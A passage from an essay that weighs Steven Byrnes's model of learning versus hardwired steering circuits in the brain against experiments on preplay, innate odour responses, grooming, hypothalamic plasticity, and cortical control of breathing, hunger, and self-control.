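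Byrnes doesn't dispute this. In a comment on his second post, he compares it to the "lottery ticket hypothesis" in machine learning, which holds that a large network with random starting weights will contain, by luck, a smaller network that already suits the task, and that training finds and strengthens it. A network that starts with random weights is a standard example of learning from scratch, so Byrnes isn't sure whom Buzsáki is arguing against.

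Byrnes is right if preplay sequences are meaningless, and a computer model shows that they could be. In *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay*, researchers simulated neurons grouped into clusters and connected at random, with no map of space. Given only simple signals from landmarks, the neurons developed realistic place fields, and the network produced preplay of tracks it had not yet encountered. The network did this best when its clusters were tight but any two neurons were still linked by a few steps. So even undisputed preplay would not show that an animal inherits knowledge of space, because, like the firing order in organoids, it may come from how the tissue is built.

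The two views differ if the existing patterns already suit the world. A reader of Byrnes's post argued that they do, because waves of activity in the cortex prepare it to expect causes and effects to be close together in space and time. Byrnes replied that the large-scale architecture could supply such a bias. To test this in the hippocampus, researchers could let animals with no experience of tracks run through ordinary spaces and through virtual ones with impossible geometry. If preplay fitted both equally well, and no better than a random clustered network would, the patterns would be arbitrary. If it fitted the ordinary spaces better, the animals would have started with information about space, and researchers would have to find out whether they had learned it from spontaneous activity.

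Byrnes's hypothesis is about whether a circuit is useful before it learns, so a test of behaviour would bear on it more directly. Researchers could silence the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus of a 16-day-old pup during its first trip away from its littermates in the dark. If the pup still took a short route home, the ability would come from elsewhere, perhaps the brainstem. If it got lost, these areas would already be useful on the first outing, and Byrnes would have to show that the pup had learned the skill in the nest.

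## Do the amygdala, striatum and hypothalamus stay on their assigned sides?

Byrnes's model puts each structure in one subsystem, and experiments can test these assignments. If part of the amygdala or striatum contains an innate link between a stimulus and the right response, that part does not learn from scratch. If the hypothalamus or midbrain can store a lot of learned detail, it is more than a set of hardwired circuits with a few adjustable settings. Researchers have found possible examples of both.

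Damage to a brain structure can make an instinct fail even if the instinct isn't stored there. The structure may only relay a signal from elsewhere, or it may steady a sequence of movements that the brainstem produces.

### Smells that repel or attract from the start

Laboratory mice that have never met a fox avoid trimethylthiazoline, a chemical in fox droppings. They approach 2-phenylethanol, which smells of roses. Both responses depend on the cortical amygdala, a region on the underside of the brain. It develops from the pallium, so it belongs with the cortex on Byrnes's map.

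According to *The smell of fear*, a review of research on TMT, Root and colleagues reported in 2014 that inhibiting the fibres from the olfactory bulb to the cortical amygdala made mice avoid TMT less and freeze less. Activating neurons at the front of the cortical amygdala caused avoidance and freezing similar to those caused by TMT.

Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, traced the rest of the path. They shone light into mice's brains whenever the mice entered one quarter of an arena. The mice avoided that quarter if the light activated the front of the cortical amygdala, and spent more time there if it activated the back. Activating an estimated few hundred neurons had about as strong an effect as activating thousands. Neurons at the front connect mostly to the medial amygdala, and those at the back mostly to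 the nucleus accumbens, which Byrnes counts as part of the striatum.

The researchers then silenced each group with a drug that affects only neurons carrying an engineered receptor. Silencing the neurons that connect to the nucleus accumbens abolished the mice's attraction to 2-phenylethanol but left their aversion to TMT intact. Silencing those that connect to the medial amygdala weakened the aversion and left the attraction intact. A general loss of smell or movement could not produce this pattern.

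It is less clear how TMT drives the avoidance pathway in particular. Howe and colleagues recorded 345 neurons in 13 mice while presenting two attractive, two neutral and two aversive odours. A computer could identify the odour from the combined activity of many neurons, but the activity evoked by two aversive odours was no more similar than the activity evoked by an aversive and an attractive one. Neurons at the front did not respond more often to aversive odours either. The mice's heads were fixed in place during the recordings, and the mice showed no reliable approach or avoidance, so the recordings may have missed whatever determines the response in a moving animal.

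Even so, the cortical amygdala seems to hold part of the instinct in its connections. Byrnes's definition requires a learning circuit to start out useless, but this wiring apparently produces useful behaviour without any learning. The conflict would remain even if the genome has supplied only large-scale wiring, which the definition allows. Byrnes could reply that the steering subsystem detects TMT by its own route and quickly teaches the cortical amygdala to respond. Nobody has ruled that out, but the learning would have to happen during the animal's first encounter with the odour.

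Smell may be an exception to Byrnes's argument that the genome cannot wire an instinct to neurons in the cortex. In the nose, each sensory neuron makes one type of odour receptor, and neurons with different receptors connect to different places in the olfactory bulb. Fibres from each place run to a restricted part of the cortical amygdala, in much the same layout in every mouse. The genome could therefore wire an instinct to a particular type of receptor through this pathway. Fibres to the piriform cortex, the main olfactory area of the cortex, don't have this layout, so innate responses in the cortical amygdala don't imply similar ones in the piriform cortex.

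### Hunting and the central amygdala

The central amygdala, a neighbouring cell group that Byrnes puts with the striatum, contributes to hunting. When Han and colleagues activated neurons there in 2017, mice attacked both insects and artificial prey. The review *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* reports that the approach is controlled by neurons that connect to the periaqueductal grey, the midbrain area that starts a mouse's escape from an overhead shadow. It attributes the attack to neurons that connect to the reticular formation, a network in the core of the brainstem.

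*Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* notes that stimulating the pathway from the central amygdala to the periaqueductal grey led to hunting only when prey or something resembling it was present. The same was true of two pathways to the periaqueductal grey that begin in or near the hypothalamus. All three pathways therefore seem to strengthen the animal's response to what it sees, while other circuits supply the movements. *Periaqueductal gray neurons encode the sequential motor program in hunting behavior* reports that midbrain neurons encode the order of the hunt, from search to pursuit, attack and eating.

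The central amygdala therefore seems to boost hunting rather than store the skill, as we would expect from Byrnes's account of thought assessors. But activating the neurons artificially bypasses whatever normally triggers them, so the result doesn't show whether those triggers are learned or innate.

A stronger test would be to silence the central amygdala in mice that had never seen prey. If they hunted normally the first time they saw it, the instinct would not require the central amygdala. If they failed, researchers would still have to find out whether the mice had lost some innate knowledge of prey or only the boost.

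### The four phases of a groom

Rodents groom in a mostly flexible order, but now and then they produce a fixed sequence of up to 25 movements. Berridge, Aldridge and colleagues (2005), in *Sequential super-stereotypy of an instinctive fixed action pattern in hyper-dopaminergic mutant mice*, describe its four phases in mice:

1. For about a second, both paws make five to ten quick ellipses around the nose.
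2. One paw at a time strokes up to about eye level, one to four times in a quarter of a second.
3. Both paws together make one to five large strokes, usually passing over the ears.
4. The mouse turns and licks its flank for several seconds.

Once the first phase has begun, an observer can predict each later movement with 80% to 90% accuracy. The whole sequence occurs more than ten thousand times as often as it would if the movements were randomly ordered. Each species has its own version, distinctive enough that zoologists can use the differences to build family trees of rodents. This makes it very unlikely that each animal invents the sequence for itself.

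Rats with a damaged striatum can still make every grooming movement, but they often fail to complete the four phases in order. Cromwell and Berridge (1996), in *Implementation of Action Sequences by a Neostriatal Site*, mapped the critical area and found that a lesion one millimetre across could be enough to disrupt the sequence. Rats that lose their motor cortex, whole neocortex or cerebellum have only temporary trouble with it. Of the parts of the learning subsystem that researchers have compared in this way, only the striatum seems permanently necessary.

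The movements themselves come from lower in the brain. In *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, Grill and Norgren studied rats whose brainstems had been disconnected from everything above. The rats did not move about, but they still groomed without prompting. When other experimenters cut the brain at successively lower levels, the fixed grooming sequence broke down gradually. The brainstem must therefore contain much of what the sequence needs, but it cannot produce the sequence reliably alone.

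Berridge and colleagues tested what the striatum adds by comparing 12 normal mice with 12 mutants whose striatum had 70% more dopamine outside its cells. The mutants made as many mistakes in the grooming sequence as the normal mice, such as skipping a phase or adding an extra lick. But after a mistake, they were roughly 50% more likely to return to the sequence and finish it. The extra dopamine seems to have strengthened the sequence as a whole. If it had only strengthened the link from each movement to the next, the mutants should have made fewer mistakes. Aldridge and Berridge, in *Brain systems for action sequences*, conclude that the striatum controls instinctive grooming by strengthening its pattern.

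The brainstem seems to contain most of the programme for grooming, and the striatum seems to help it run reliably, but the striatum may also hold some of the pattern. About 40% of the neurons recorded in the rat striatum fire in ways that reflect the order of the grooming movements. *A groom with a view* (Markowitz, 2023) discusses newer recordings in which groups of striatal neurons together represented key features of grooming. Neither finding shows whether these neurons generate the order or track it.

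The lesions also don't show whether the striatum's role is innate. Rodents groom every day, so a striatum that learns from scratch could learn to support a sequence that the brainstem keeps producing. Researchers could test this by preventing striatal connections from changing in rat pups before they first produce the sequence. If the rats still groomed normally as adults, and striatal damage then disrupted the sequence, the striatum would have an innate role that Byrnes's model does not allow.

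### How much can the hypothalamus learn?

Byrnes's test for a steering circuit is whether only a few quantities change with experience. The result depends on what the circuit turns out to store:

| What changes with experience | The simplest explanation | A finding that would indicate richer learning |
|---|---|---|
| Male mice attack more readily after winning fights | One connection grows stronger | Aggression rises only towards particular opponents or in particular places |
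| Rats want more salt after repeated shortages | One baseline rises | The rats learn which situations lead to a shortage |
| Hypothalamic cells respond more differently to males and females | Two groups of cells suppress each other more strongly | The cells learn to separate arbitrary groups, such as two families of mice |
| Maps of sight, sound and eye movement realign | Eight quantities shift and stretch the maps | Different parts of a map change independently |

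Fights between mice provide the best evidence of a small change with a large effect. Stagkourakis and colleagues (2020) found that repeated victories strengthened the connection from an area between the amygdala and the hippocampus to certain cells in the hypothalamus. Artificially strengthening this connection increased the effect of winning on aggression, and weakening it reduced the effect. In about a quarter of the mice, winning did not increase aggression or strengthen the connection. These mice also had less testosterone, and giving them more produced both changes.

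The connection consists of many synapses, so it works as Byrnes's simple counter of victories only if those synapses change together. If only the synapses active during a particular fight grew stronger, the connection might store something about that opponent. A general rise in aggression is consistent with both possibilities.

The salt result fits Byrnes's description more easily. He cites Pereira-Derderian and colleagues (2016) as evidence that the rat hypothalamus increases its baseline appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages. An animal that has often run short of salt probably lives where it is scarce, and raising one setting, the baseline appetite, is enough to prepare the animal for the next shortage.

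The finding about males and females is harder to explain as a change in a setting. Remedios and colleagues (2017) studied cells in the ventromedial hypothalamus, a region that male mice need for fighting and mating. In males with little social experience, encounters with males and with females activated overlapping groups of cells. The groups separated as the mice gained experience. Half an hour of sexual experience with a female was enough to separate them, but investigating other mice without mounting or attacking them was not.

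Such rapid separation suggests that the circuit was already prepared to distinguish the sexes. Stronger suppression between two existing groups of cells might produce the separation, which could require adjusting only one quantity. The change might also have occurred in the amygdala or cortex, with the hypothalamic cells reflecting it. However, this learning affects which cells respond to which animal, so it resembles learning a category more than keeping a count of victories does. Researchers could test whether similar experience can teach the cells a distinction that evolution is unlikely to have prepared, such as one between two families of mice.

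Some lasting changes in the hypothalamus may not involve learning at all. Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025), in *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, propose that groups of hypothalamic cells maintain states such as aggression as a "line attractor". This means that the cells' joint activity can settle at any point along a line and stay there for a while. Its position gives the intensity of the state. A simple model shows how a group of cells can do this:

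τ dx/dt = −x + wx + I

Here x is the group's activity, I is its input, τ is how long activity would last if the cells did not excite each other, and w is how strongly they do. When the input stops, activity fades over a time of τ/(1 − w). If τ is 0.1 seconds, that is about 0.2 seconds when w is 0.5 and about 100 seconds when w is 0.999. A male could therefore stay aggressive well after a rival had left, even if no connection between his neurons had changed. In this model a large population of cells can represent a single quantity, which is a reason not to use a circuit's number of neurons to estimate how much it can learn.

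David Anderson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology took part in the work on fights, on males and females, and on line attractors, so results from other laboratories would make the conclusions about the hypothalamus more secure.

### Lining up sight and sound in the midbrain

If the superior colliculus's maps of sights, sounds and eye movements disagree, the animal looks in the wrong place. Byrnes suggests that the colliculus detects the error when a target is still off-centre after the eyes have moved, and shifts the maps slightly to correct it.

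His guess of about eight adjustable quantities follows if one map stays fixed and each of the other two needs a shift and a stretch in both the horizontal and vertical directions (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). Suppose an animal wears prisms that displace everything it sees by 10 degrees. If each attempt corrects a tenth of the remaining mismatch, the mismatch falls to 9 degrees after the first attempt and to about 3.5 after the tenth. A larger colliculus would not make those eight numbers more useful, so on this account the circuit isn't a scalable learner.

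Experiments on barn owls suggest that the colliculus can learn more than this. Eric Knudsen and his colleagues raised young owls with prisms that shifted their view to one side. Over several weeks, the sound map in the owls' midbrain shifted to match, and nerve fibres grew new connections while many of the old ones remained. In 2000 Joshua Gold and Knudsen fitted each owl with a device in one ear that distorted sounds differently at different pitches. Neurons in the owls' counterpart of the colliculus adjusted differently from one pitch to another, which could not result from shifting and stretching a whole map. A map with 100 places that corrected ten bands of pitch separately at each place would have 1,000 adjustable quantities.

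Byrnes's test is hardest to apply here. He defines learning from scratch by how useful a circuit is before it learns, but he identifies small adjustments mainly by how many quantities change. The owl's sound map may start out roughly correct and still have many quantities to adjust, so it does not fall clearly into either category. It would then be closer to a network that evolution has pretrained and experience refines than to an empty memory or a counter. Byrnes rejects the pretrained-network picture for the cortex.

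### Moving the border or blurring it

Byrnes can accommodate the cortical amygdala by moving it to the steering subsystem. He already expects minor exceptions and has redrawn the border before. The mouse atlas of Yao and colleagues also puts some amygdala neurons in the same broad group as hypothalamic neurons. A small region with innate responses to a few odours does little to weaken the claim that the rest of the cortex learns from scratch.

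But if he moves a structure to the steering side whenever someone finds an instinct in it, his claim about structures becomes true by definition. He needs a way to draw the border before seeing how a circuit behaves. Embryonic origin does not provide one, because the cortical amygdala grows from the pallium, as the cortex does, yet helps to produce unlearned responses. Genes are not yet a reliable guide either. Howe and colleagues found that 88% of the excitatory neurons at the front of the cortical amygdala use the gene VGluT2, which is typical of structures below the cortex, while 97% of those at the back use VGluT1, which is typical of the cortex. This difference does not mark the border, because both ends help to produce unlearned responses, and silencing the VGluT2 neurons did not reduce the aversion to TMT.

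Moving the owl's midbrain to the learning side would not help if its map is useful before it learns. Here the two subsystems seem to differ by degree, with some circuits starting out useful and then learning a fair amount. Byrnes accepts in principle that the categories blend into each other, so his model can accommodate this, but he could no longer infer that if the cortex, striatum or cerebellum does something useful, it must have learned to do it. That may still be a good working assumption for language or planning, where the genome has no labelled channel to build on, but for a mouse's response to a smell or a rat's grooming, researchers have to test it circuit by circuit.

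## Can the cortex overrule an innate drive, and for how long?

Hardwired circuits send teaching signals up to the cortex, and the cortex sends fibres down to the circuits behind fear, anger and hunger. People also act against innate drives when they hold their breath, stay up all night or, in a few cases, starve themselves to death for a cause. In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem determines the valence of every thought, so evidence that the cortex can overrule a drive without support from another drive would count against the model.

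### Paths from the cortex to the drive circuits

The cortex's most direct path to the innate drives starts in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Some of its cells send fibres to the hypothalamus, and some to the periaqueductal grey, the midbrain area where a mouse's escape begins. *Emotion and the Cardiovascular System* reports that in macaques, three prefrontal areas connect strongly with one column of the periaqueductal grey and much more weakly with the rest. Rats have counterparts of two of these areas but apparently not of the third, so rodent experiments may understate how much control a primate's cortex has.

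The insula, a patch of cortex hidden in a fold at the side of the brain, receives signals about taste and from the internal organs. It sends fibres to the hypothalamus, the amygdala and the brainstem. The hypothalamus also influences the insula. In 2017 Yoav Livneh, Mark Andermann and colleagues found that neurons in the mouse insula responded to signs of food when the mice were hungry but much less when they were full. Switching on hunger neurons in the hypothalamus of full mice brought the response back. So any influence the insula has on eating depends partly on the state of the hypothalamus.

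Other paths pass through the amygdala and the septum. Prefrontal fibres can activate inhibitory cells in the amygdala, which reduce its output to the hypothalamus and midbrain. The lateral septum receives signals from the hippocampus and sends inhibitory fibres to the hypothalamus. In 2016 Dayu Lin's laboratory reported that activating this septal path could stop a male mouse in the middle of an attack.

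The cortex can also bypass the drive circuits and control the muscles through the spinal cord. An animal might therefore resist a drive in two ways, by inhibiting the circuit behind it or by withholding the movements that would satisfy it.

### Silencing one path in mice

In *Prefrontal cortical control of a brainstem social behavior circuit* (2016; published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2017), Franklin, Silva and colleagues tested what the path to the periaqueductal grey does. Once a day for three days, they put an aggressive male mouse into another male's home cage. A wire mesh separated the two for five minutes. The researchers then removed it, and the intruder repeatedly attacked the resident for ten minutes. In the control group, the mesh stayed in place.

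A week later, they put an aggressor behind the mesh again. The defeated mice investigated it for less time than the control mice did and darted away more often. They also avoided a female but not an unfamiliar object, so they had not become timid about everything.

The researchers then tried to produce the same behaviour in mice that had never lost a fight. They gave neurons of the medial prefrontal cortex the same kind of engineered receptor that Howe and colleagues used in the cortical amygdala, then infused the silencing drug into the periaqueductal grey, where it should affect only the cortical fibres that end there. The undefeated mice now investigated the aggressor for less time, broke off sooner and retreated more, much like the defeated mice. More neurons in their periaqueductal grey became active. Infusing the drug into the superior colliculus, just above, did not change their behaviour.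 The cortex therefore seems to restrain the midbrain's defensive response enough for a mouse to approach an unfamiliar aggressor.

The effects were modest. Each group had 10 to 12 mice, and the difference in time spent investigating was barely significant (p = 0.047). The drug had no detectable effect on defeated mice, which Franklin and colleagues took as a sign that defeat had already weakened the path. But the difference between the drug's effects in defeated and undefeated mice was not statistically significant on any of the three measures of behaviour.

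The restraint is indirect. The prefrontal cells that reach the periaqueductal grey are excitatory, and in brain slices they directly excited only 13% of the excitatory neurons recorded there. But activating the prefrontal fibres cut the rate of other excitatory signals reaching those neurons to about 59% of its normal level. The cortex apparently reduces the signals from the periaqueductal grey's other inputs, possibly including those from the hypothalamus that promote defence. This could explain how the cortex has an effect even though it contained only 6% of the cells traced as inputs to these neurons, compared with about 90% in the hypothalamus and thalamus.

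The experiment also helps to show whether defeat changes the brainstem's own connections or the signals it receives from the cortex. After defeat, stimulating the prefrontal cortex evoked the same response in the periaqueductal grey as before, but stimulating the thalamus evoked a smaller response in the prefrontal cortex. The lasting change therefore seems to be in the cortex's inputs, as Byrnes would expect, although tests on so few mice could miss a small change elsewhere.

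Other experiments suggest that the prefrontal cortex does more than suppress fear. Xu and colleagues found that prefrontal excitatory neurons fired more while mice were avoiding others, and that reducing this activity restored social contact (described in *Neural Circuits Underlying Social Fear in Rodents*). Yet *Molecular and neurocircuitry mechanisms of social avoidance* describes an experiment in which stimulating the same region abolished the avoidance that follows repeated defeat. The likeliest explanation is that neighbouring cells have different targets and opposite effects. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) have since described a separate path to the hypothalamus that regulates both social avoidance and learned fear in male mice (*Top-down medial prefrontal cortex-to-hypothalamic paraventricular nucleus circuit regulates social avoidance*).

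### What happens when the restraint is gone

In the 1920s the physiologist Walter Cannon and his colleague Sydney Britton removed the cortex of cats and saw fits of what they called "sham rage". A light touch could make a cat arch its back, lash its tail, raise its hair, claw and bite. The attacks had no clear target and usually ended soon after the touch did. In 1928 Cannon's student Philip Bard removed more and more of the brain above the brainstem. The cats still showed rage as long as he left the rear part of the hypothalamus in place, so the circuits that produce it must be there or lower down.

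The effect on rage depends on which part of the cortex a surgeon removes. In 1948 Bard and Vernon Mountcastle removed only the neocortex from cats, leaving the older cortex and the amygdala intact, and the cats became unusually placid. When they then removed the amygdala and nearby tissue, the cats became ferocious. Other laboratories found that damage to the amygdala made cats tamer, so the contrast between the neocortex and these older structures isn't reliable either. Damage to the septum also makes rats fierce, but the effect fades within weeks, so either other structures can take over the restraint or the drive circuits adjust.

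Byrnes's model can explain sham rage without assuming that the cortex opposes the hypothalamus. A normal cat's learned circuits predict that a hand on its back is harmless. Without that prediction, the hardwired circuits have only their own crude sensory information, and a touch from behind might be a predator. Losing the cortex would then remove information that normally calms the drive. The results from Franklin and colleagues' mice fit this explanation as well as they fit the idea that the cortex acts as a brake.

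In people, damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes can lead to rudeness, reckless spending, unwanted sexual advances or overeating. In 2007 Joshua Woolley and colleagues offered sandwiches to people with several kinds of dementia and let them eat as many as they liked. A few kept eating large amounts after saying they were full, and all of these had frontotemporal dementia, which destroys the frontal and temporal lobes. They had lost the most tissue in the insula, the striatum and part of the frontal cortex, all on the right side. Because the damage extended beyond the cortex and also affected planning and judgement, the study can't show whether they had lost the ability to restrain themselves or the motives to stop.

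### How long a person can hold their breath

The limits of voluntary control are clearest in breathing. In *Factors Affecting Voluntary Breath-Holding Duration and Breaking Point in Young Adults*, people who started with full lungs held their breath for about 78 seconds on average. Parkes (2005), in *Breath-holding and its breakpoint*, reviews nearly a century of experiments and concludes that normal adults cannot hold their breath until they pass out. At the breaking point, the pressure of oxygen in the lungs has typically fallen from about 100 to 62 millimetres of mercury. People lose consciousness at around 27, so they usually start breathing again well before they are in danger.

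Motivation and attention make some difference to how long people can hold their breath. Distracting tasks lengthen a breath-hold by 13% to 19%, and practice over several attempts can lengthen it by up to 37%. Breathing pure oxygen beforehand nearly doubles the time, and some people who prepared this way or by breathing rapidly have lasted 14 minutes or more. They still took a breath before their thinking was noticeably impaired.

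Low oxygen and high carbon dioxide can't fully explain why people eventually have to take a breath, as W. S. Fowler showed in 1954. He asked eight people to hold their breath to the breaking point, then gave them eight breaths of a gas with so little oxygen and so much carbon dioxide that it made their levels of both worse. They could immediately hold their breath for another 20 seconds, and after eight more breaths of the same gas they could do it again. The act of breathing itself had relieved the urge. A later study of 24 people confirmed the result.

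Parkes argues that the cortex never stops the brainstem's breathing rhythm, so a person holding their breath blocks only the movement. The heart normally speeds up slightly with each breath in, and in ten people who held their breath for several minutes, this pattern continued from the start of the hold. Late in a breath-hold, the diaphragm, the main breathing muscle, begins to contract in time with the rhythm. *The application of breath-holding in sports* divides a breath-hold into an "easy-going" phase before these contractions begin and a "struggle" phase afterwards, which depends as much on determination as on the gases in the blood.

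The discomfort of holding one's breath may come partly from the diaphragm. When researchers numbed the nerves that control it in three volunteers, breath-holds lasted about twice as long. Five patients with a rare condition that removes the normal response to carbon dioxide, which is part of the innate drive to breathe, also lasted almost twice as long as other people their age, and the experimenters had to tell four of them to stop. The samples are tiny, but the patients' results suggest that the innate drive sets much of the limit on breath-holding.

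Trained divers are a partial exception to Parkes's rule. *Effects of hyperventilation on repeated breath-holding while in a fasting state* reports that their arterial oxygen has fallen to about 20 millimetres of mercury, which is below the estimated limit for consciousness. Practice can evidently delay the breath until a diver is close to blacking out.

### Refusing food until death

People can, by contrast, resist hunger until they die. *Intermittent Fasting* lists several hunger strikers who died, including Terence MacSwiney, the Lord Mayor of Cork, after 74 days in 1920, and Bobby Sands, a member of the Irish Republican Army, after 66 days in 1981. Ten prisoners died in the 1981 strike. The families of several others agreed to medical treatment after the men lost consciousness, so those men had not given in to hunger either.

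Macfie (1920), in *Death from Starvation*, wrote that MacSwiney's fast lasted so long that many suspected his supporters of feeding him in secret, and that newspapers had quoted experts who thought such a fast impossible. Macfie disagreed, because professional fasters had gone up to 45 days without food. According to *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a person of normal weight who drinks but doesn't eat survives for two to three months on average, and one who also refuses water dies within about a week. It also warns that long fasting can severely impair a striker's capacity to make decisions. The last weeks of a strike may therefore depend less on willpower than the first weeks do.

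The Minnesota starvation experiment is better evidence than long fasts of how strong the drive to eat remains, because many people who eat nothing report that hunger fades after the first few days. In 1944 and 1945 the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues put 36 conscientious objectors on roughly half their normal food for 24 weeks, and the men lost about a quarter of their weight. They had volunteered hoping to help starving people in Europe, and most kept to the diet.

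But hunger took over much of their thinking. They talked and dreamed about food, collected recipes, lingered over meals and licked their plates, while their interest in sex and in other people declined. A few broke the rules, and the main results covered only 32 men. Once they could eat freely, many ate enormous amounts and still felt hungry. *Traditional and Medical Applications of Fasting* describes a similar rebound in a man who fasted for 31 days and then drank so much fruit juice that he needed hospital treatment. In both cases, the drive to eat persisted while the men held back from eating.

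### Why breathing defeats the will and eating does not

How long the cortex can overrule a drive depends largely on what the hardwired circuits can do without it. The brainstem can produce a complete breath, because air is always available and breathing always uses the same few muscles. It can also produce a swallow, but only once food is in the mouth. Rats whose brainstems have been disconnected from everything above will swallow food placed in their mouths but won't look for any. A hungry prisoner has to reach for food, pick it up and chew it, and in people the cortex controls most of those movements. The hypothalamus can make the thought of eating more attractive and the thought of refusing more unpleasant, but it can't produce those movements itself.

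| Drive | What hardwired circuits can do alone | What happens when a person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing | produce the whole breath | a breath comes, usually within a minute or two |
| Sleep | bring on sleep, at first in lapses of a few seconds | sleep comes; the longest well-documented attempt lasted about 11 days |
| Thirst | cause thirst and save water in the kidneys | death within about a week |
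| Hunger | cause hunger, save energy and swallow food already in the mouth | death after two to three months |

Natural selection may also explain why the cortex can overrule hunger for much longer than the urge to breathe. A body stores enough oxygen for a few minutes and enough fat for weeks. An animal that misjudged when to breathe would die before it could learn from the mistake, while one that put off a meal to escape a predator or feed its young would often benefit. Thirst is a partial exception, since dehydration can kill within a week, yet thirst can't force anyone to drink. The evolutionary explanation is plausible but hard to test.

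### A controller or a stronger motive?

People who resist a drive often describe a struggle between reason and an urge. Many psychologists have explained this by proposing that a separate controller in the prefrontal cortex suppresses urges or corrects the value a person puts on them.

The best-known brain-imaging evidence comes from a 2009 study by Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel. They asked 37 dieters to rate foods for taste and for health, and then to choose between foods in a scanner. Nineteen usually turned down tasty but unhealthy food, and the other 18 usually did not. In everyone, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked how much the person wanted the food. This activity reflected both taste and health in the dieters who usually resisted, but only taste in the others. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher up at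 the side, was more active when people resisted, and it seemed to influence activity in the ventromedial region.

A simple formula, with invented numbers, shows what this could mean:

value = taste + w × health

Here w is the weight a person gives to health. Suppose cake scores 4 for taste and −3 for health, and an apple scores 2 for both. If w is 0.2, cake is worth 3.4 and the apple 2.4, so the person chooses the cake. If w is 0.8, cake is worth 1.6 and the apple 3.6, so the person chooses the apple. On the controller account, the dorsolateral cortex raises w through effort. But Hare, Rangel and a colleague found in 2011 that prompting people to think about health changed their choices and the value signal in much the same way. The dorsolateral cortex may therefore do little more than direct attention. Both areas are also in the cortex, so the experiment doesn't show the cortex suppressing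 a hypothalamic drive.

A popular version of the theory held that each act of restraint uses up some of the controller's limited supply of willpower, an effect called ego depletion. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolate gave up sooner on an impossible puzzle. A 2010 review of 198 tests found a medium-sized average effect. But in a study published in 2016, 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants all ran the same test of the effect and found it was close to zero. A second attempt, led by Kathleen Vohs, a long-standing proponent of the idea, also found almost nothing in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 participants. These failures badly damage the claim that willpower runs out, but a controller could exist without a limited supply.

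Byrnes argues that a hunger striker's wish to eat and wish for freedom both come ultimately from innate drives, so he does not see the conflict as reason against instinct. On this view, the striker refuses food only as long as the drives behind that plan outweigh hunger. In the formula above, w would depend on how strongly thoughts of health engage other drives, such as fear of illness or the wish for admiration.

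This account has to explain why people make vows and lock away the biscuits to protect a diet, but hardly anyone plans ahead to make sure they break it. If both motives come from similar hardwired circuits, both should be equally short-sighted. Byrnes answers that when people plan to restrain themselves, they think about themselves and so about how they look to others, which engages social drives such as pride. The explanation suits hunger strikers, who act in public and for a group. It suits a secret dieter less well, though people can feel proud of what nobody else has seen. Byrnes has rewritten this part of his account several times, and it has much less evidence than his claims about reflexes.

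Animal experiments show that drives compete. In 2016 Michael Krashes's laboratory reported that hunger, or artificial activation of hunger neurons, made mice less responsive to thirst and to innate threats when food was within reach. The mice did this without training, so at least some of the weighing seems to be built in. These experiments don't show that a person's political convictions compete with drives in the same way.

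### Fewer temptations

Good self-control seems to depend more on experiencing fewer temptations than on resisting them. In 2012 Wilhelm Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues gave 205 German adults devices that prompted them several times a day for a week to report their desires. People who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals, and resisted desires less often. In 2017 Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht followed students through a term and found that those who experienced fewer temptations made more progress towards their goals, while trying harder to resist made no clear difference.

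Byrnes can explain this easily, since a plan with strong enough support meets little opposition. But people with good self-control may also avoid places where they would be tempted, may have formed good habits, or may have been born with weaker appetites. People would also give the same reports if a controller stopped their urges before they became conscious. The findings are mainly evidence against the idea that everyday self-control consists of effortful struggle.

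### Experiments that could decide

The two accounts partly agree, because a controller needs something to determine its goals, and Byrnes doesn't deny that the prefrontal cortex helps people keep a plan in mind. The accounts differ on whether a goal can keep holding back a drive once no other innate drive supports it. To test this, researchers could train a hungry mouse to leave food alone in order to reach a companion, then silence the hypothalamic cells that make company rewarding. Byrnes's account predicts that the mouse would soon go back to the food, even with its prefrontal cortex intact. If the mouse kept refusing the food long after company had stopped being rewarding, and habit could not explain the refusal, the cortex would be holding back a drive by itself.

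Researchers could investigate the separate question of how the restraint works by recording from hunger neurons. If the neurons became quieter whenever a trained animal refused food it could see and reach, the cortex would be turning down the drive, as it seems to do for fear in Franklin and colleagues' mice. If the neurons fired as strongly as before, the drive would be intact and only the eating would have stopped, just as the breathing rhythm continues when a person holds their breath. The researchers would have to compare the refusals with trials in which the animal ate, because hunger neurons already quieten when a hungry mouse sees food it is about to eat.

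## How tightly do innate signals limit what a person can come to want?

Byrnes thinks that a hunger striker's motivation comes entirely from innate drives. Even if he is right, those drives might determine what people want almost completely or hardly at all. Writers who agree that the genome shapes motives disagree about how much it does, and some of their claims can be tested in cases where a child's upbringing conflicts with the child's biology.

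### How much the genome could specify

Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think the genome specifies a great deal about what people want. Cosmides and Tooby argue that a mind with only general-purpose learning could not discover what to want. A young man cannot learn from experience that close relatives tend to have less healthy children together, because the consequences come too late and he sees too few of them. But natural selection can favour people who avoid close relatives as partners without knowing why. Cosmides and Tooby infer that humans have many specialised mechanisms with built-in content, such as those for recognising kin, detecting cheats and choosing mates. Pinker's *How the Mind Works* (1997) extends this reasoning to friendship, rivalry and the arts.

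Byrnes agrees that evolution must supply a standard, since an animal cannot learn from the world alone whether it is dividing its time well between finding food and finding a mate. But in *Neuroscience of human sexual attraction triggers (3 hypotheses)* (2025), he separates the question of why a preference evolved from the question of how the brain produces it, and rejects almost every aspect of "evolved modularity" as an answer to the second.

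In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that the genome can specify very little of what a person comes to want. He compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the engineer can't write code that reads the AI's estimate of how many trees exist, because nobody knows which parts of the network will represent trees. Like Byrnes, Turner concludes that the genome can wire innate circuits to the senses but not to learned concepts, so it can't build a detector for thoughts of death, infidelity or higher-status people.

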